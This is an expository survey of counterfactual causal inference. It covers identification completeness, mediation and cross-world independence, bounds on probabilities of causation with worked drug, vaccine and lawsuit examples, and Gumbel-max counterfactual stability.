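Shpitser and Pearl proved that ID* is sound, meaning that its formulas are always correct. They also proved that it is complete, meaning that whenever it fails, two models with the same graph and the same results in every experiment give different answers to the query. Many of the pairs in their proof extend the two-coin example with variables that indicate whether the number of 1s among their causes is odd or even. So when ID* fails, no other method can derive the answer from the same graph and experiments.

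In a graph with X → Y and a hidden common cause of the two, ID* fails on the effect on the untreated, even though subtraction gives the answer for a two-valued treatment. These results are compatible because the failure means that some models with that graph disagree, and those models may have three or more treatment levels. ID* doesn't use the information that there are only two. Stronger assumptions can identify even more counterfactuals. Shpitser and Pearl mention that all of them are identified if the model is linear.

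*Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) removed the unrealistic requirement that every experiment be available. Its algorithm takes whatever experiments and records the analyst has, and it is complete for that collection. (Later work also admits counterfactual data.) The paper also extended the method to nested counterfactuals, in which one variable is set to the value it would have had under a different intervention. *Counterfactual Graphical Models* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2024) gave three rules for deriving such results by hand, and these rules are complete for the same task.

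### Direct and indirect effects

Nested counterfactuals come up when someone asks how a treatment works. Suppose the trial drug acts partly through an enzyme Z and partly in some other way, so that the graph has the arrows X → Z, Z → Y and X → Y, and each variable has its own independent noise. As before, the enzyme is active in 60% of treated and 20% of untreated patients. The recovery rates are now:

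| | Enzyme active | Enzyme inactive |
|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 80% | 55% |
| Without the drug | 70% | 45% |

These figures again give 70% recovery with the drug and 50% without it. How many patients would recover if they took the drug but each patient's enzyme stayed in the state it would have had without it? That outcome is Y_{1,Z_0}, and the natural direct effect is the difference between its average and the untreated recovery rate. We can calculate it as follows:

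- P(Y_{1,Z_0} = 1) = Σ_z P(Y_{1,z} = 1, Z_0 = z). This splits patients by the state their enzyme would have without the drug. Correa and colleagues prove that any nested counterfactual can be unpacked this way.
- = Σ_z P(Y_{1,z} = 1) · P(Z_0 = z), if Y_{1,z} and Z_0 are independent.
- = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | X = 1, Z = z) · P(Z = z | X = 0), because the graph has no hidden common causes.

The last line is the mediation formula. Here it gives 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.60, so the natural direct effect is 10 percentage points. The natural indirect effect, which some researchers use to define an agent's instrumental control over a variable, is the change that results when the patient goes without the drug but her enzyme behaves as if she had taken it. It is also 10 points (0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.50). The two effects don't always add up to the drug's total effect, but they do here because an active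 enzyme adds 25 points with or without the drug.

The second line of the derivation assumes that Y_{1,z} and Z_0 are independent. This is called cross-world independence because Y_{1,z} describes a patient who takes the drug and Z_0 describes the same patient without it. It holds in this model because Z_0 depends only on the enzyme's noise and Y_{1,z} only on the noise for recovery.

### A variable on both paths

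Even when the noise terms are independent, experiments and the causal graph do not always settle a counterfactual. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives an example in which the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. Everything except the headaches affects survival directly. Experiments and the graph do not settle how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics as though they had not had AZT and everything else responded normally.

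Pneumonia is the problem because it affects survival along two paths. For the direct path, we need the patient's pneumonia status with AZT, and for the path through antibiotics, we need her status without AZT. The calculation therefore includes the joint probability of her pneumonia status in both worlds, which experiments don't determine. Avin and colleagues call a variable like this a recanting witness, because its value along one path can contradict its value along the other. We can answer the same question about painkillers, since headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

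Their proof includes a numerical example. A treatment affects a binary variable R, which equals 1 in two thirds of untreated units and one third of treated ones. A second variable V copies R. The outcome is 0 only if R and V are both 0 and a fair coin also comes up 0. We want the probability of outcome 0 when V responds to the treatment but the direct path from R to the outcome behaves as if there had been no treatment. Because the coin is fair, this is half the probability that a unit has R = 0 both with and without the treatment. Two models with independent noise terms agree on every experiment but give different answers. In one, no unit has R = 0 in both cases, so the answer is 0. In the other, a third of units do, so it is 1/6.

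Avin and colleagues show that, when all the noise terms are independent, a recanting witness is the only obstacle to identifying the effect along chosen paths. An extra assumption can remove the obstacle. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, consider two. One is that the shared variable's values with and without treatment are independent. The second is that one of these values determines the other, for example because units keep their ranks. The two assumptions lead to different formulas for the effect, and the data give no reason to prefer either, so Robins and Richardson advise against adopting such assumptions just to get an answer.

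### Whether anyone can test independence between worlds

Robins and Richardson raise a more basic objection that applies even without a recanting witness. No experiment on treatment, enzyme and recovery can test whether Y_{1,z} and Z_0 are independent. An experimenter would have to withhold the drug, record the enzyme's state, return the patient to her original condition, and then give her the drug while holding the enzyme in the recorded state. This is rarely possible, and it is impossible if the outcome is death.

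Suppose a gene controls the enzyme only in untreated patients and affects recovery only in treated ones. The gene makes Z_0 and Y_{1,z} dependent, but every experiment would give the same results as if they were independent, because no patient is both treated and untreated. The mediation formula gives 60%, but the true value could be anywhere from 35% to 75%, depending on how strong the gene's effects are. The natural direct effect could therefore be anywhere from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 25.

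One could reply that such a gene is a hidden common cause, so the graph was wrong to omit it. On this view, all dependence between different variables' potential responses comes from common causes, and a correct graph includes them. This is reasonable, but the practical problem remains, since no experiment on the three variables would reveal the omission. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, report that critics also find the assumption hard to justify from background knowledge.

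In an online exchange, *On Mediation, counterfactuals and manipulations* (Richardson, Robins and Pearl, 2010), Pearl replied that counterfactuals get their meaning from scientific laws, not from particular interventions, and that Newton could attribute the tides to the moon without thinking about how to move it. Richardson answered that he and Robins did not object to counterfactuals, only to untestable assumptions that produce definite estimates. He knew of few cases in epidemiology or the social sciences where anyone knew enough to justify such assumptions. Robins and Richardson concede that the line between testable and untestable claims is less sharp than it looks, because many experiments are unethical or infeasible and every experiment rests on assumptions.

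Pearl's more practical reply, which Robins and Richardson discuss, uses the example of a nicotine-free cigarette. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. People who smoke the new cigarette would then have a smoker's exposure to the other toxins and a non-smoker's blood pressure. Their heart attack rate is the nested quantity, with smoking as the treatment and blood pressure in place of the enzyme. Health officials would like to know this rate before the cigarette goes on sale.

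Robins and Richardson agree that the quantity matters here, but they argue that the story changes the model by splitting smoking into nicotine and everything else, which an experimenter could in principle set separately. In the larger graph, the heart attack rate without nicotine but with the other toxins is an ordinary interventional probability. The mediation formula then follows without assuming independence between worlds, and a trial of the new cigarettes could prove the formula wrong. To treat the drug and the enzyme the same way, someone would have to name a component of the drug that acts only on the enzyme. Trying to name one sometimes leads to a practical experiment, but it can also show that the supposed intervention is far-fetched.

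Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, developed this idea into a general theory of mediation without nested counterfactuals. They proved that, in models with independent noise, their theory remains closely tied to the nested approach unless there is a recanting witness.

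## Bounds on the probability that one thing caused another

When no experiment can settle a counterfactual question, researchers can instead ask one that an experiment could settle, as Robins, Richardson and Shpitser do for mediation. That is harder for a patient who wants to know whether a drug cured her, but she can accept a range for the probability that it did instead of a single number, and sometimes the range is narrow.

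Pearl (1999), in *Probabilities of causation*, defined three quantities that such a patient, or her lawyer, might ask about:

- The probability of necessity, PN = P(Y_0 = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1), is the chance that a treated patient who recovered would not have recovered without the drug.
- The probability of sufficiency, PS = P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0), is the chance that an untreated patient who did not recover would have recovered with the drug. This is the question about Ana.
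- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS = P(Y_1 = 1, Y_0 = 0), is the share of helped patients in the whole population.

Every patient the drug would help either took it and recovered or went without it and did not recover, so PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) · PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) · PS.

### Limits from the trial alone

Two things can't happen together more often than either of them happens. In the 70/50 trial, the drug helps a patient if they would recover with it but not without it. We know that 70% of patients would recover with the drug and 50% would fail to recover without it, so the drug helps at most 50% of patients.

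The lower limit comes from applying the same rule to the patients who always recover. They recover without the drug, so they make up at most 50% of the population. But 70% recover with the drug, and those who would not have recovered anyway are the helped patients, so at least 20% are helped. In general:

max[0, P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1)] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(Y_1 = 1), P(Y_0 = 0)]

Narrowing these limits requires more data or more assumptions, because the best-matched and opposed models of the trial reach the two ends. For the trial's participants, the same two models give bounds of 29% to 71% for PN and 40% to 100% for PS.

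The last two ranges apply only to people whose treatment was assigned at random. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) points out that a trial alone puts no limit on PN or PS for people who choose their own treatment, since these people may be unusual in ways that affect the outcome.

### What people's choices add

Suppose the drug goes on sale in a town whose people resemble the trial's participants. Half of them take it, and they all recover. The other half decline it, and none of them recover. Together with the trial, the town's records show that the drug did nothing for anyone who took it, even though the records alone make it look fully effective.

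According to the trial, 50 out of every 100 people in the town would recover if nobody took the drug. None of the 50 decliners recover without it, so the people who would recover must be the 50 takers, who would all have recovered anyway. The trial also implies that 70 would recover if everybody took the drug. The takers account for 50 of these, so the other 20 are decliners whom the drug would have helped. The remaining 30 decliners would not recover either way. The drug would therefore help exactly 20% of the town and harm nobody.

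In a second town, half the people again take the drug, but everybody recovers. The 50 decliners are therefore the 50 people who would recover without the drug, so all 50 takers needed it. Of the 70 who would recover if everybody took it, 50 are takers and 20 are decliners, so the drug would harm the other 30 decliners. The drug would help 50% of people and harm 30%, even though the trial results are the same as in the first town.

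Patients' choices provide this information because they can depend on response type, a link that a trial deliberately breaks. People who choose for themselves, or their doctors, may have noticed what works for them, and their choices then sort the response types into two groups, takers and decliners. For each group, the records give one recovery rate and subtraction from the trial results gives the other, as it did for the effect on the untreated. In the first town, the takers' recovery rate is 100% with or without the drug, and the decliners' is 40% with it and 0% without it. Each pair of rates includes 0% or 100%, so each allows only one mix of response types.

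Usually the rates are less extreme, and we have to apply the trial limits to takers and decliners separately and add up the results. This gives the formulas that Tian and Pearl found by a different route. Write p₁ and p₀ for the trial's recovery rates with and without the drug, and r for the overall recovery rate in the records. Then PNS is at least the largest of

- 0
- p₁ − p₀
- r − p₀
- p₁ − r

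and at most the smallest of

- p₁
- 1 − p₀
- P(X = 1, Y = 1) + P(X = 0, Y = 0)
- p₁ − p₀ + P(X = 1, Y = 0) + P(X = 0, Y = 1)

In the first town, the second lower limit and the last upper limit are both 0.2. The probability of necessity lies between (r − p₀) / P(X = 1, Y = 1) and (1 − p₀ − P(X = 0, Y = 0)) / P(X = 1, Y = 1). If the first expression is below 0, the lower limit is 0, and if the second is above 1, the upper limit is 1.

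In the earlier example where 90% of takers and 40% of decliners recovered, the helped share is between 20% and 45%, and PN is between 33% and 44%. Shu and Li (2026) note in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* that the records add no information to the trial if people's choices are unrelated to their response types.

Tian and Pearl illustrate the formulas with an invented lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, who took a painkiller. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the manufacturer argues that the drug is nearly harmless. When people choose for themselves, half take the drug, and 2 in 1,000 users die, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users. Among 2,000 such people, the trial's rate implies that 28 would die if nobody took the drug. The 1,000 non-users already account for all 28 deaths, so no user would have died without the drug. The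 drug therefore killed both users who died, and PN is 100%.

The conclusion is sensitive to small changes in the data, though. If 15 instead of 14 in 1,000 patients had died without the drug in the trial, the lower limit on PN would have been 0%. Such an argument therefore needs very large samples.

Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021), in *Causes of Effects*, apply the formulas to a scarce vaccine. Among people over sixty, 57% survive with it and 37% without it. Among younger people, the figures are 55% and 45%. The average effect is larger for the old, but the share whom the vaccine would save is 20–57% for the old and 10–55% for the young. Mueller and colleagues point out that records of people's choices could narrow these ranges to 20–40% for the old and 40–55% for the young, and conclude that this could reverse the priority, putting the young first.

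However, if the vaccine saves at least 40% of the young but raises their survival by only 10 points, it must also kill at least 30% of them. Giving a dose to a random young person would save fewer lives on balance than giving it to a random old person. The share of people helped would be a good guide for allocating doses only if doctors could identify who would be helped.

### Assuming that the drug harms nobody

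Monotonicity is the assumption that no patient would recover without the drug but fail to recover with it. This rules out the harmed type, so the helped share is exactly p₁ − p₀, and only the best-matched model of the trial remains. With both trial data and records, PN and PS under monotonicity equal the lower limits given by the general formulas. These figures are therefore still valid minimums if monotonicity does not hold.

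Epidemiologists often report (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ as the "attributable fraction" of cases due to an exposure. Tian and Pearl object to the name because the fraction compares two rates, and it equals the probability of causation only if there is no confounding and the exposure never protects anyone. If only the first condition holds, the fraction is a lower limit on that probability.

Data can refute monotonicity. If the drug never prevents a recovery, giving it to more people can't lower the number of recoveries, so the recovery rate in the records has to lie between the trial's two rates. In the second town it was 100%, above the upper limit of 70%, so either the assumption fails there or the town differs from the trial population. Subgroup data can also refute monotonicity. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives an example in which treatment doubles the overall recovery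 rate, from 18% to 36%. Treatment raises the rate from 12% to 60% in one half of the population but lowers it from 24% to 12% in the other half, so it must harm some people in the second half.

Data can pass these tests even when monotonicity is false. When 90% of takers and 40% of decliners recover, the overall rate is 65%, which lies between 50% and 70% as monotonicity requires. But models in which the drug harms up to 25% of patients fit the same data. Tian and Pearl prove that their inequalities are the strongest test that such data allow, because any data that satisfy them fit some monotone model.

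Accepting monotonicity therefore usually requires knowing how the treatment works. A pharmacologist might accept it for an antidote that binds a poison and does nothing else, but not for the hormone supplement that overdoses some of the people who take it. Dawid and colleagues think the assumption may be too strong and prefer to measure more variables.

### Measuring more variables

The simplest variable to add is one that treatment can't affect, such as sex or age. We compute the bounds in each group and average them, weighted by group size. The averaged bounds are never wider than the bounds for the whole population.

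Mueller and colleagues show how much this can help with an observational study of 700 patients. Of the 464 who took a drug, 68% recovered, compared with 54% of the others. Most of the men took the drug, and 88% of those who did recovered, compared with 98% of the men who didn't. Among women, 1% recovered with the drug and 11% without it. If sex is the only common cause of drug use and recovery, the drug can help at most 2% of men, because the other 98% would recover without it. It can help at most 1% of women, because the rest wouldn't recover even with it. So at most about 7 of the 314 recoveries among takers can be due to the drug. An analyst who used sex only to correct the two overall recovery rates for confounding would conclude that the drug might help up to 30% of the population.

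The ranges for individual groups can lie outside the range for the population. In another of their examples, a vaccine would save between 27.5% and 50% of the population, but 55–75% of people of one ancestry and 0–25% of people of the other. These ranges are consistent because the population figure is the average of the two group figures. A person who knows her ancestry should use the range for her group.

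Measuring a variable on the path from treatment to outcome can also narrow the bounds. The enzyme measurements lowered the upper limit in the 70/50 trial from 50% to 38%, because the drug could help only patients whose enzyme it switched on or off. Dawid and colleagues describe a trial in which 30% of headaches go away with aspirin and 12% without it. For someone who took aspirin and recovered, the probability that the aspirin was responsible is between 60% and 100%. Suppose aspirin works only through an intermediate state, which occurs in 25% of people who take it and 2.5% of people who don't. If 90% of people recover in that state and 10% otherwise, the range shrinks to 60–76%.

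The lower limit does not change, because people may still keep their ranks at both steps. If aspirin also affects recovery in ways that bypass the intermediate state, measuring that state may not help. In one example, the formula that uses the intermediate state gives an upper limit of 95%, while ignoring that state gives 88%, so the analyst should use 88%. All these calculations assume that no hidden factor affects both the intermediate state and recovery, which randomising the aspirin does not guarantee.

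### Computing bounds for any graph

In *Counterfactual Probabilities* (1994), Balke and Pearl turned the search for bounds into an optimisation problem. If a variable and its direct causes have finitely many values, the variable's noise matters only because it selects which function maps the causes to the variable. For a binary outcome with one binary cause, there are four such functions, which are the four response types. A model with one label per function can therefore reproduce every counterfactual of the original model. The data constrain the probabilities of the labels, and an optimiser finds the smallest and largest counterfactual probabilities that satisfy those constraints.

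Their main example is another invented lawsuit. The maker of PeptAid, an antacid, mails samples to randomly chosen households, and researchers record who takes PeptAid and who develops an ulcer:

| | Sample sent | No sample sent |
|---|---|---|
| Took PeptAid, ulcer | 14% | 32% |
| Took PeptAid, no ulcer | 17% | 32% |
| No PeptAid, ulcer | 67% | 4% |
| No PeptAid, no ulcer | 2% | 32% |

The bounds show that PeptAid lowers the risk of an ulcer by between 15 and 23 percentage points on average. Mr. Smith received a sample, took it and developed an ulcer. What is the chance that he would have developed one without PeptAid?

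A short calculation gives the upper limit. If sent a sample, 67% of people would not take PeptAid and would get an ulcer. If not sent one, 32% would not take PeptAid and would stay healthy. Assuming the mailing affects ulcers only by getting people to take PeptAid, no one belongs to both groups, because such a person would both get and not get an ulcer without PeptAid. The two groups therefore make up 99% of the population. People who would take the sample and get an ulcer, but would also have got one without PeptAid, belong to neither group, so they are at most 1% of the population. Since 14% would take the sample and get an ulcer, at most 1 in 14 of them, or 7%, would have had an ulcer anyway. So although PeptAid is good for people on average, there is at least a 93% chance that it caused Mr. Smith's ulcer.

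In this example the constraints and the objective are sums of unknown probabilities, so the problem is a linear program, which can be solved reliably. Other graphs involve products of probabilities. In the enzyme example, the helped share was 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 because the two steps had independent noise. If those probabilities were unknown, the objective would be a polynomial. Balke and Pearl warn that an optimiser may then stop at a local maximum, which would make the upper limit too low.

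Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, extended the method to every acyclic graph whose observed variables take finitely many values. They group variables connected by hidden common causes, directly or through a chain. To reproduce every counterfactual, a noise variable needs no more labels than the product of the numbers of possible functions for the variables in its group. For example, 2 × 4 = 8 labels are enough for a hidden common cause of a binary treatment and a binary outcome.

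A binary variable with three binary causes has 256 possible functions, and one with five has more than 4 billion. Even a single treatment and outcome with ten values each lead to 100 billion unknowns. Shu and Li avoid this calculation for a large family of questions about one treatment and one outcome, such as the probability that a customer would buy one product at one price and a different product at another. They prove that a formula gives the exact limits for any number of values. The proof uses the fact that a response type matters only through whether it gives each of the outcomes named in the question.

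For other graphs, solving the polynomial program can take exponentially long, so Zhang and colleagues use sampling. Their program starts with a prior distribution over the unknown probabilities, then repeatedly samples a label for each person in the data and updates the probabilities to match. Each round produces a complete model, from which the program computes the counterfactual probability. The lowest and highest values approximate the bounds. In one test with three ten-valued variables, each hidden cause had 10²¹ possible labels, but the program only had to store those assigned to the 1,000 records. It gave a range of 49–85% for a counterfactual probability whose true value was 64%.

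With unlimited data, the full range of sampled answers approaches the exact bounds, as long as the prior doesn't rule out any answer. A 95% interval is harder to interpret because the data provide no evidence for one answer within the bounds over another, so the interval may be narrower than the bounds only because of the prior.

### Choosing the next experiment

If the range is too wide to be useful, an experiment may narrow it. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (Maringgele and Etesami, 2026) ranks experiments by how much each is guaranteed to narrow the range, whatever the result.

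Suppose records show that 20% of people took a drug and recovered, 10% took it and didn't, 30% went without and recovered, and 40% went without and didn't. The helped share is then between 0% and 60%. Measuring the recovery rate either when everyone is treated or when no one is guarantees a range at most 50 percentage points wide. Measuring both guarantees a range at most 40 points wide. The range may turn out to be much narrower, as it did in the two towns, but no one can guarantee that before measuring.

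A graph with seven binary variables allows 16,384 candidate experiments, and finding the best set within a budget is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Maringgele and Etesami therefore start with two quick checks of the graph. One discards experiments whose results the records already determine, and the other discards many that can't affect the mechanisms relevant to the question. On average, these checks removed between half and 88% of the candidates. On some very small graphs, evaluating all 152 candidates took at least 7.4 hours, while evaluating the remaining 48 took 1.1 hours.

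They also tried the method on survey data from 5,833 Americans. Given the graph they assumed, the effect of physical activity on the chance of not having diabetes was between −45 and +42 percentage points. The best single experiment was to make people active, which would narrow the range by at least 50 points, compared with 36 for making them inactive. But if the analyst also knew how many people get diabetes because of activity, making people inactive would be better, narrowing the range by at least 78 points. So analysts can't choose experiments just by ranking each one on its own.

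The share of people who get diabetes because of activity is a counterfactual, and an ordinary trial can't measure it. Maringgele and Etesami include it because their list can contain assumptions as well as experiments, each with a cost. Assuming the share is zero, which is monotonicity again, would put the effect between 7 and 42 points. An assumption can narrow the range as much as an experiment, but the narrower range is wrong if the assumption is false. The method also requires a known graph and exact probabilities for the recorded variables.

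### The dispute over using these numbers in court

In many civil cases, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant's action more probably than not caused the injury. Courts have often accepted a relative risk (RR) above 2 as sufficient, which means the injury is more than twice as common among exposed people as among unexposed people. Without confounding, the probability of necessity (PN) is at least 1 − 1/RR, so a relative risk above 2 implies that PN is above 50%.

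A defendant can't disprove causation by showing that the relative risk is below 2. If the 70% and 50% in our trial were rates of injury, the relative risk would be only 1.4, but PN could be as high as 71%. In Mr. A's case, the relative risk in the trial was about 1.1, yet the drug certainly killed him.

Pearl and the statistician Philip Dawid disagree about how a court should interpret such probabilities. In *A Note on Causes of Effects*, Pearl argues that PN is a mathematical translation of the law's "but for" test, which is met if the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's action. He also finds it ironic that Dawid was dismissing counterfactuals as "metaphysical" when this formula had already been used to show that they can answer such questions.

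Dawid does not reject counterfactual reasoning about what caused an outcome that has already happened, and in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) recalls arguing in 2000 that some form of it appears unavoidable. But Dawid maintains that people underestimate how hard these questions are to model, and that methods for predicting a treatment's effects don't simply carry over to them. Dawid, Musio and Murtas describe several of the difficulties. The court has to decide what the alternative was, since someone who had not taken aspirin might have taken paracetamol instead. It also has to treat the people in a study as similar to the plaintiff. The answer also depends on what the person judging knows. Someone who sees Ann take an aspirin may infer that her headache is bad, whereas Ann already knows how bad it is.

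In their example of the treatment that doubled recovery, one more fact about a person can change the bounds considerably. If we know only that she took the treatment and recovered, the probability that the treatment was responsible is between 67% and 100%. If we also learn that she belongs to the half of the population that usually benefits, it is between 80% and 100%. If she belongs to the other half, it is between 0% and 100%, and she can no longer show that the treatment was more likely than not the cause.

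Pearl answers that the probability always refers to a class of people who match the person in the case on everything known about her. That settles what the number means, but the court still has to find such a class, and the more facts are in evidence, the fewer people in any study will match her on all of them.

The two sides agree on the formula and the bounds, so they mostly dispute how useful these are in a courtroom. *On the Causes of Effects*, a reply to Pearl by Dawid, Faigman and Fienberg (2015), treats the practical challenge for trial courts as separate from the statistical problem. The PeptAid and painkiller cases show that the bounds can sometimes decide a case, but both cases are invented, with numbers chosen to produce that result. Dawid, Musio and Murtas end with a harder case, in which the best available evidence puts the probability of causation between 40% and 80%. The "more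 probable than not" standard gives a judge no rule for handling that range.

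## Gumbel-max models and the counterfactual stability condition

Monotonicity can turn a range like 40–80% into a single number, but it only makes sense if some outcomes are better than others, which is not always the case. A patient leaving intensive care might go to a surgical ward, a heart ward or a rehabilitation clinic, and assuming that a drug never makes an outcome worse doesn't tell us how it affects where she goes.

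Experiments also leave more undetermined when there are more than two outcomes. To answer every counterfactual question about two treatments, we need to know how often each untreated outcome occurs with each treated one. With k outcomes there are k² such shares, and a trial leaves (k − 1)² of them free. Monotonicity fixes the one free share when there are two outcomes, but there are four free shares with three outcomes and nine with four.

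Oberst and Sontag (2019) met this problem in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* when they wanted to check treatment policies. A policy is a rule that chooses each treatment based on the patient's history or current condition, and a computer can learn one from hospital records. The records also show how likely each next condition is after each treatment. But those probabilities don't determine what would have happened to a particular patient under the computer's policy, which is what Oberst and Sontag wanted to know.

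### Reordering the categories

A simple way to pick a category at random is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, one per category, with lengths equal to the probabilities. A program then draws a number U between 0 and 1 and returns the category whose interval contains it. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four categories:

| Category | Probability under the actual action | Probability under the alternative | Changes by a factor of |
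|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| 3 | 30% | 25% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |

Suppose the outcome was category 2. If the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, then category 2 covers 0.25 to 0.5 under the actual action, so U must lie there. Under the alternative action, category 1 has no interval, category 2 covers 0 to 0.25, and category 3 covers 0.25 to 0.5. The outcome would therefore have been category 3.

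If we swap the last two intervals, so that the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, category 2 still covers 0.25 to 0.5 under the actual action, and we learn the same thing about U. But under the alternative action, category 4 covers 0.25 to 0.75, so the outcome would have been category 4.

Both orders give the same probabilities under every intervention, so no experiment can distinguish them. Even so, category 3 seems like a strange answer. The alternative action makes category 3 less likely and leaves the probability of category 2 unchanged, so there is no obvious reason it would move anyone from 2 to 3.

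### What stability requires

Oberst and Sontag propose a condition that rules out such answers, which they call counterfactual stability. Write p for the probabilities under the actual action and p′ for those under the alternative. If the actual outcome was i, the counterfactual outcome can be a different category j only if

p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i

Under the stability condition, one outcome can change to another only if the second outcome's probability rose by a larger factor (or fell by a smaller one). In the example, a patient in category 2 can't move to category 3, because 0.83 is less than 1. She can move to category 4, but stability doesn't require it. In some stable models she would certainly have stayed in category 2, and in others, including the one with the reordered intervals, she would certainly have moved to category 4.

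With only two outcomes, the stability condition determines the counterfactuals. In the 70/50 trial, the drug multiplies the probability of recovery by 1.4 and the probability of non-recovery by 0.6, so under stability, anyone who recovered without the drug would also have recovered with it. The same reasoning applies whenever a drug makes recovery more likely, because the two probabilities sum to 1 and non-recovery must become less likely. Stability therefore implies monotonicity, meaning that the drug harms nobody, and only the best-matched model of the trial is stable.

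In the two-coin example, the treatment changes neither probability, so both factors are 1 and stability doesn't allow anyone's outcome to change. This rules out Model B, in which the treatment reverses every outcome, but allows Model A, in which it does nothing.

Counterfactual stability differs in one way from monotonicity as epidemiologists usually state it. They name the favourable direction in advance, so a trial in which the drug lowers the recovery rate refutes monotonicity. Under stability, the data determine the direction, so the same result would imply that the drug helped nobody.

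This makes stability depend on which variables the model includes. In the example from Dawid, Musio and Murtas, a treatment doubles the overall recovery rate but lowers it from 24% to 12% in one half of the population. An analyst who couldn't tell the two halves apart and assumed stability would conclude that the treatment harms nobody, when it harms at least 12% of the half whose recovery rate falls.

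### The Gumbel-max rule

Stability is a condition on models, and with more than two categories it doesn't by itself give a probability for each outcome. Oberst and Sontag therefore chose a particular model that satisfies it. Each category j gets its own independent noise term g_j, and the outcome is the category with the highest score:

Y = the j that maximises log p_j + g_j

The noise follows the standard Gumbel distribution, which a program can sample by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log u). With this noise, category j has the highest score with probability p_j, so the rule can reproduce any set of probabilities.

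To see why, let E_j = e^(−g_j), which has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The category with the highest score is also the one with the smallest E_j / p_j, so we can treat the choice as a race in which category j has speed p_j and finishing time E_j / p_j. With exponential times, each category's chance of winning is proportional to its speed, so category j wins with probability p_j.

Oberst and Sontag trace the rule to work on consumer choice from 1959, long before it was used for counterfactuals. In that field, the score is how much a consumer values an option, and the noise stands for tastes the researcher can't see. It is less obvious what a separate noise term for each possible outcome would stand for in a patient.

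The proof that the rule is stable takes only a few lines. Suppose the actual outcome was i and the counterfactual outcome is j. Then the same noise terms satisfy both of these inequalities:

- log p_i + g_i > log p_j + g_j, because i won under the actual action.
- log p′_j + g_j > log p′_i + g_i, because j wins under the alternative.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the noise terms and leaves log p_i + log p′_j > log p_j + log p′_i. Rearranging gives p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i, which is the stability condition.

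### Sampling the noise after seeing the outcome

For a particular patient, the abduction step requires noise terms that are consistent with her actual outcome. The simplest method is to draw a set of noise terms, check which category it produces, and discard the set if that category doesn't match her outcome. For an outcome with a probability of 1%, this discards about 99% of the draws.

A faster method uses a special property of Gumbel noise: the winning score is independent of which category wins. A program can therefore draw the winning score first and then fill in the rest:

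1. Draw the winning score M from a standard Gumbel distribution.
2. For the category i that occurred, set g_i = M − log p_i.
3. For each other category j, draw g_j from a Gumbel distribution cut off at M − log p_j, so that its score can't exceed M.
4. Add the same noise terms to the log-probabilities under the alternative action, and see which category wins now.

*Probabilistic Counterfactual Inference for Discrete Outcomes in Gaussian-Process Causal Models* (Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel, 2026) gives an exact formula for the third step, g_j = −log(p_j·e^(−M) − log V), where V is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

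Suppose a patient's outcome could be bad, better or best. The probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. She went untreated and her outcome was "better". Suppose the program draws M = 0.4, V = 0.5 for "bad" and V = 0.9 for "best". The noise terms are then 0.19 for bad, 1.60 for better and 0.82 for best. Without treatment, the scores are −1.42, 0.40 and 0.13, so "better" has the highest score, as it must to match the observed outcome. With treatment, the scores are −1.42, −0.01 and 0.31, so "best" has the highest score. In this draw, treatment would have improved her outcome. Repeating the procedure thousands of times gives the probability of each counterfactual outcome.

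### Calculating the same case by hand

This example comes from *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022). It is small enough to solve exactly by treating the categories as runners in a race.

The patient would also have been "better" with treatment if "better" wins both races. "Better" runs more slowly with treatment and "best" runs faster, so the treated race is harder to win. Winning it requires E_bad to be above E_better and E_best to be above 3·E_better. An exponential variable with mean 1 exceeds t with probability e^(−t). If E_better = t, both conditions hold with probability e^(−t)·e^(−3t), and averaging over t gives ∫ e^(−t)·e^(−4t) dt = 1/5. Since 30% of untreated patients are "better", the chance that this patient would also have been "better" with treatment is 0.2 / 0.3, or 67%.

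For treatment to have made her outcome bad, "better" must win the untreated race and "bad" must win the treated one. That happens if E_bad is between ⅔·E_better and E_better, and E_best is above 3·E_bad. The probability is ¼ × (3/11 − 1/5) = 1/55, or about 1.8%. Dividing by 30% gives 6%. The remaining 27% is the chance that she would have had the best outcome.

Drawing from intervals in the order bad, better, best gives a different answer. Her U lies between 0.2 and 0.5. With treatment, "better" covers 0.2 to 0.4 and "best" covers everything above 0.4.

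| Model | Better | Best | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 67% | 27% | 6% |
| Ordered intervals | 67% | 33% | 0% |

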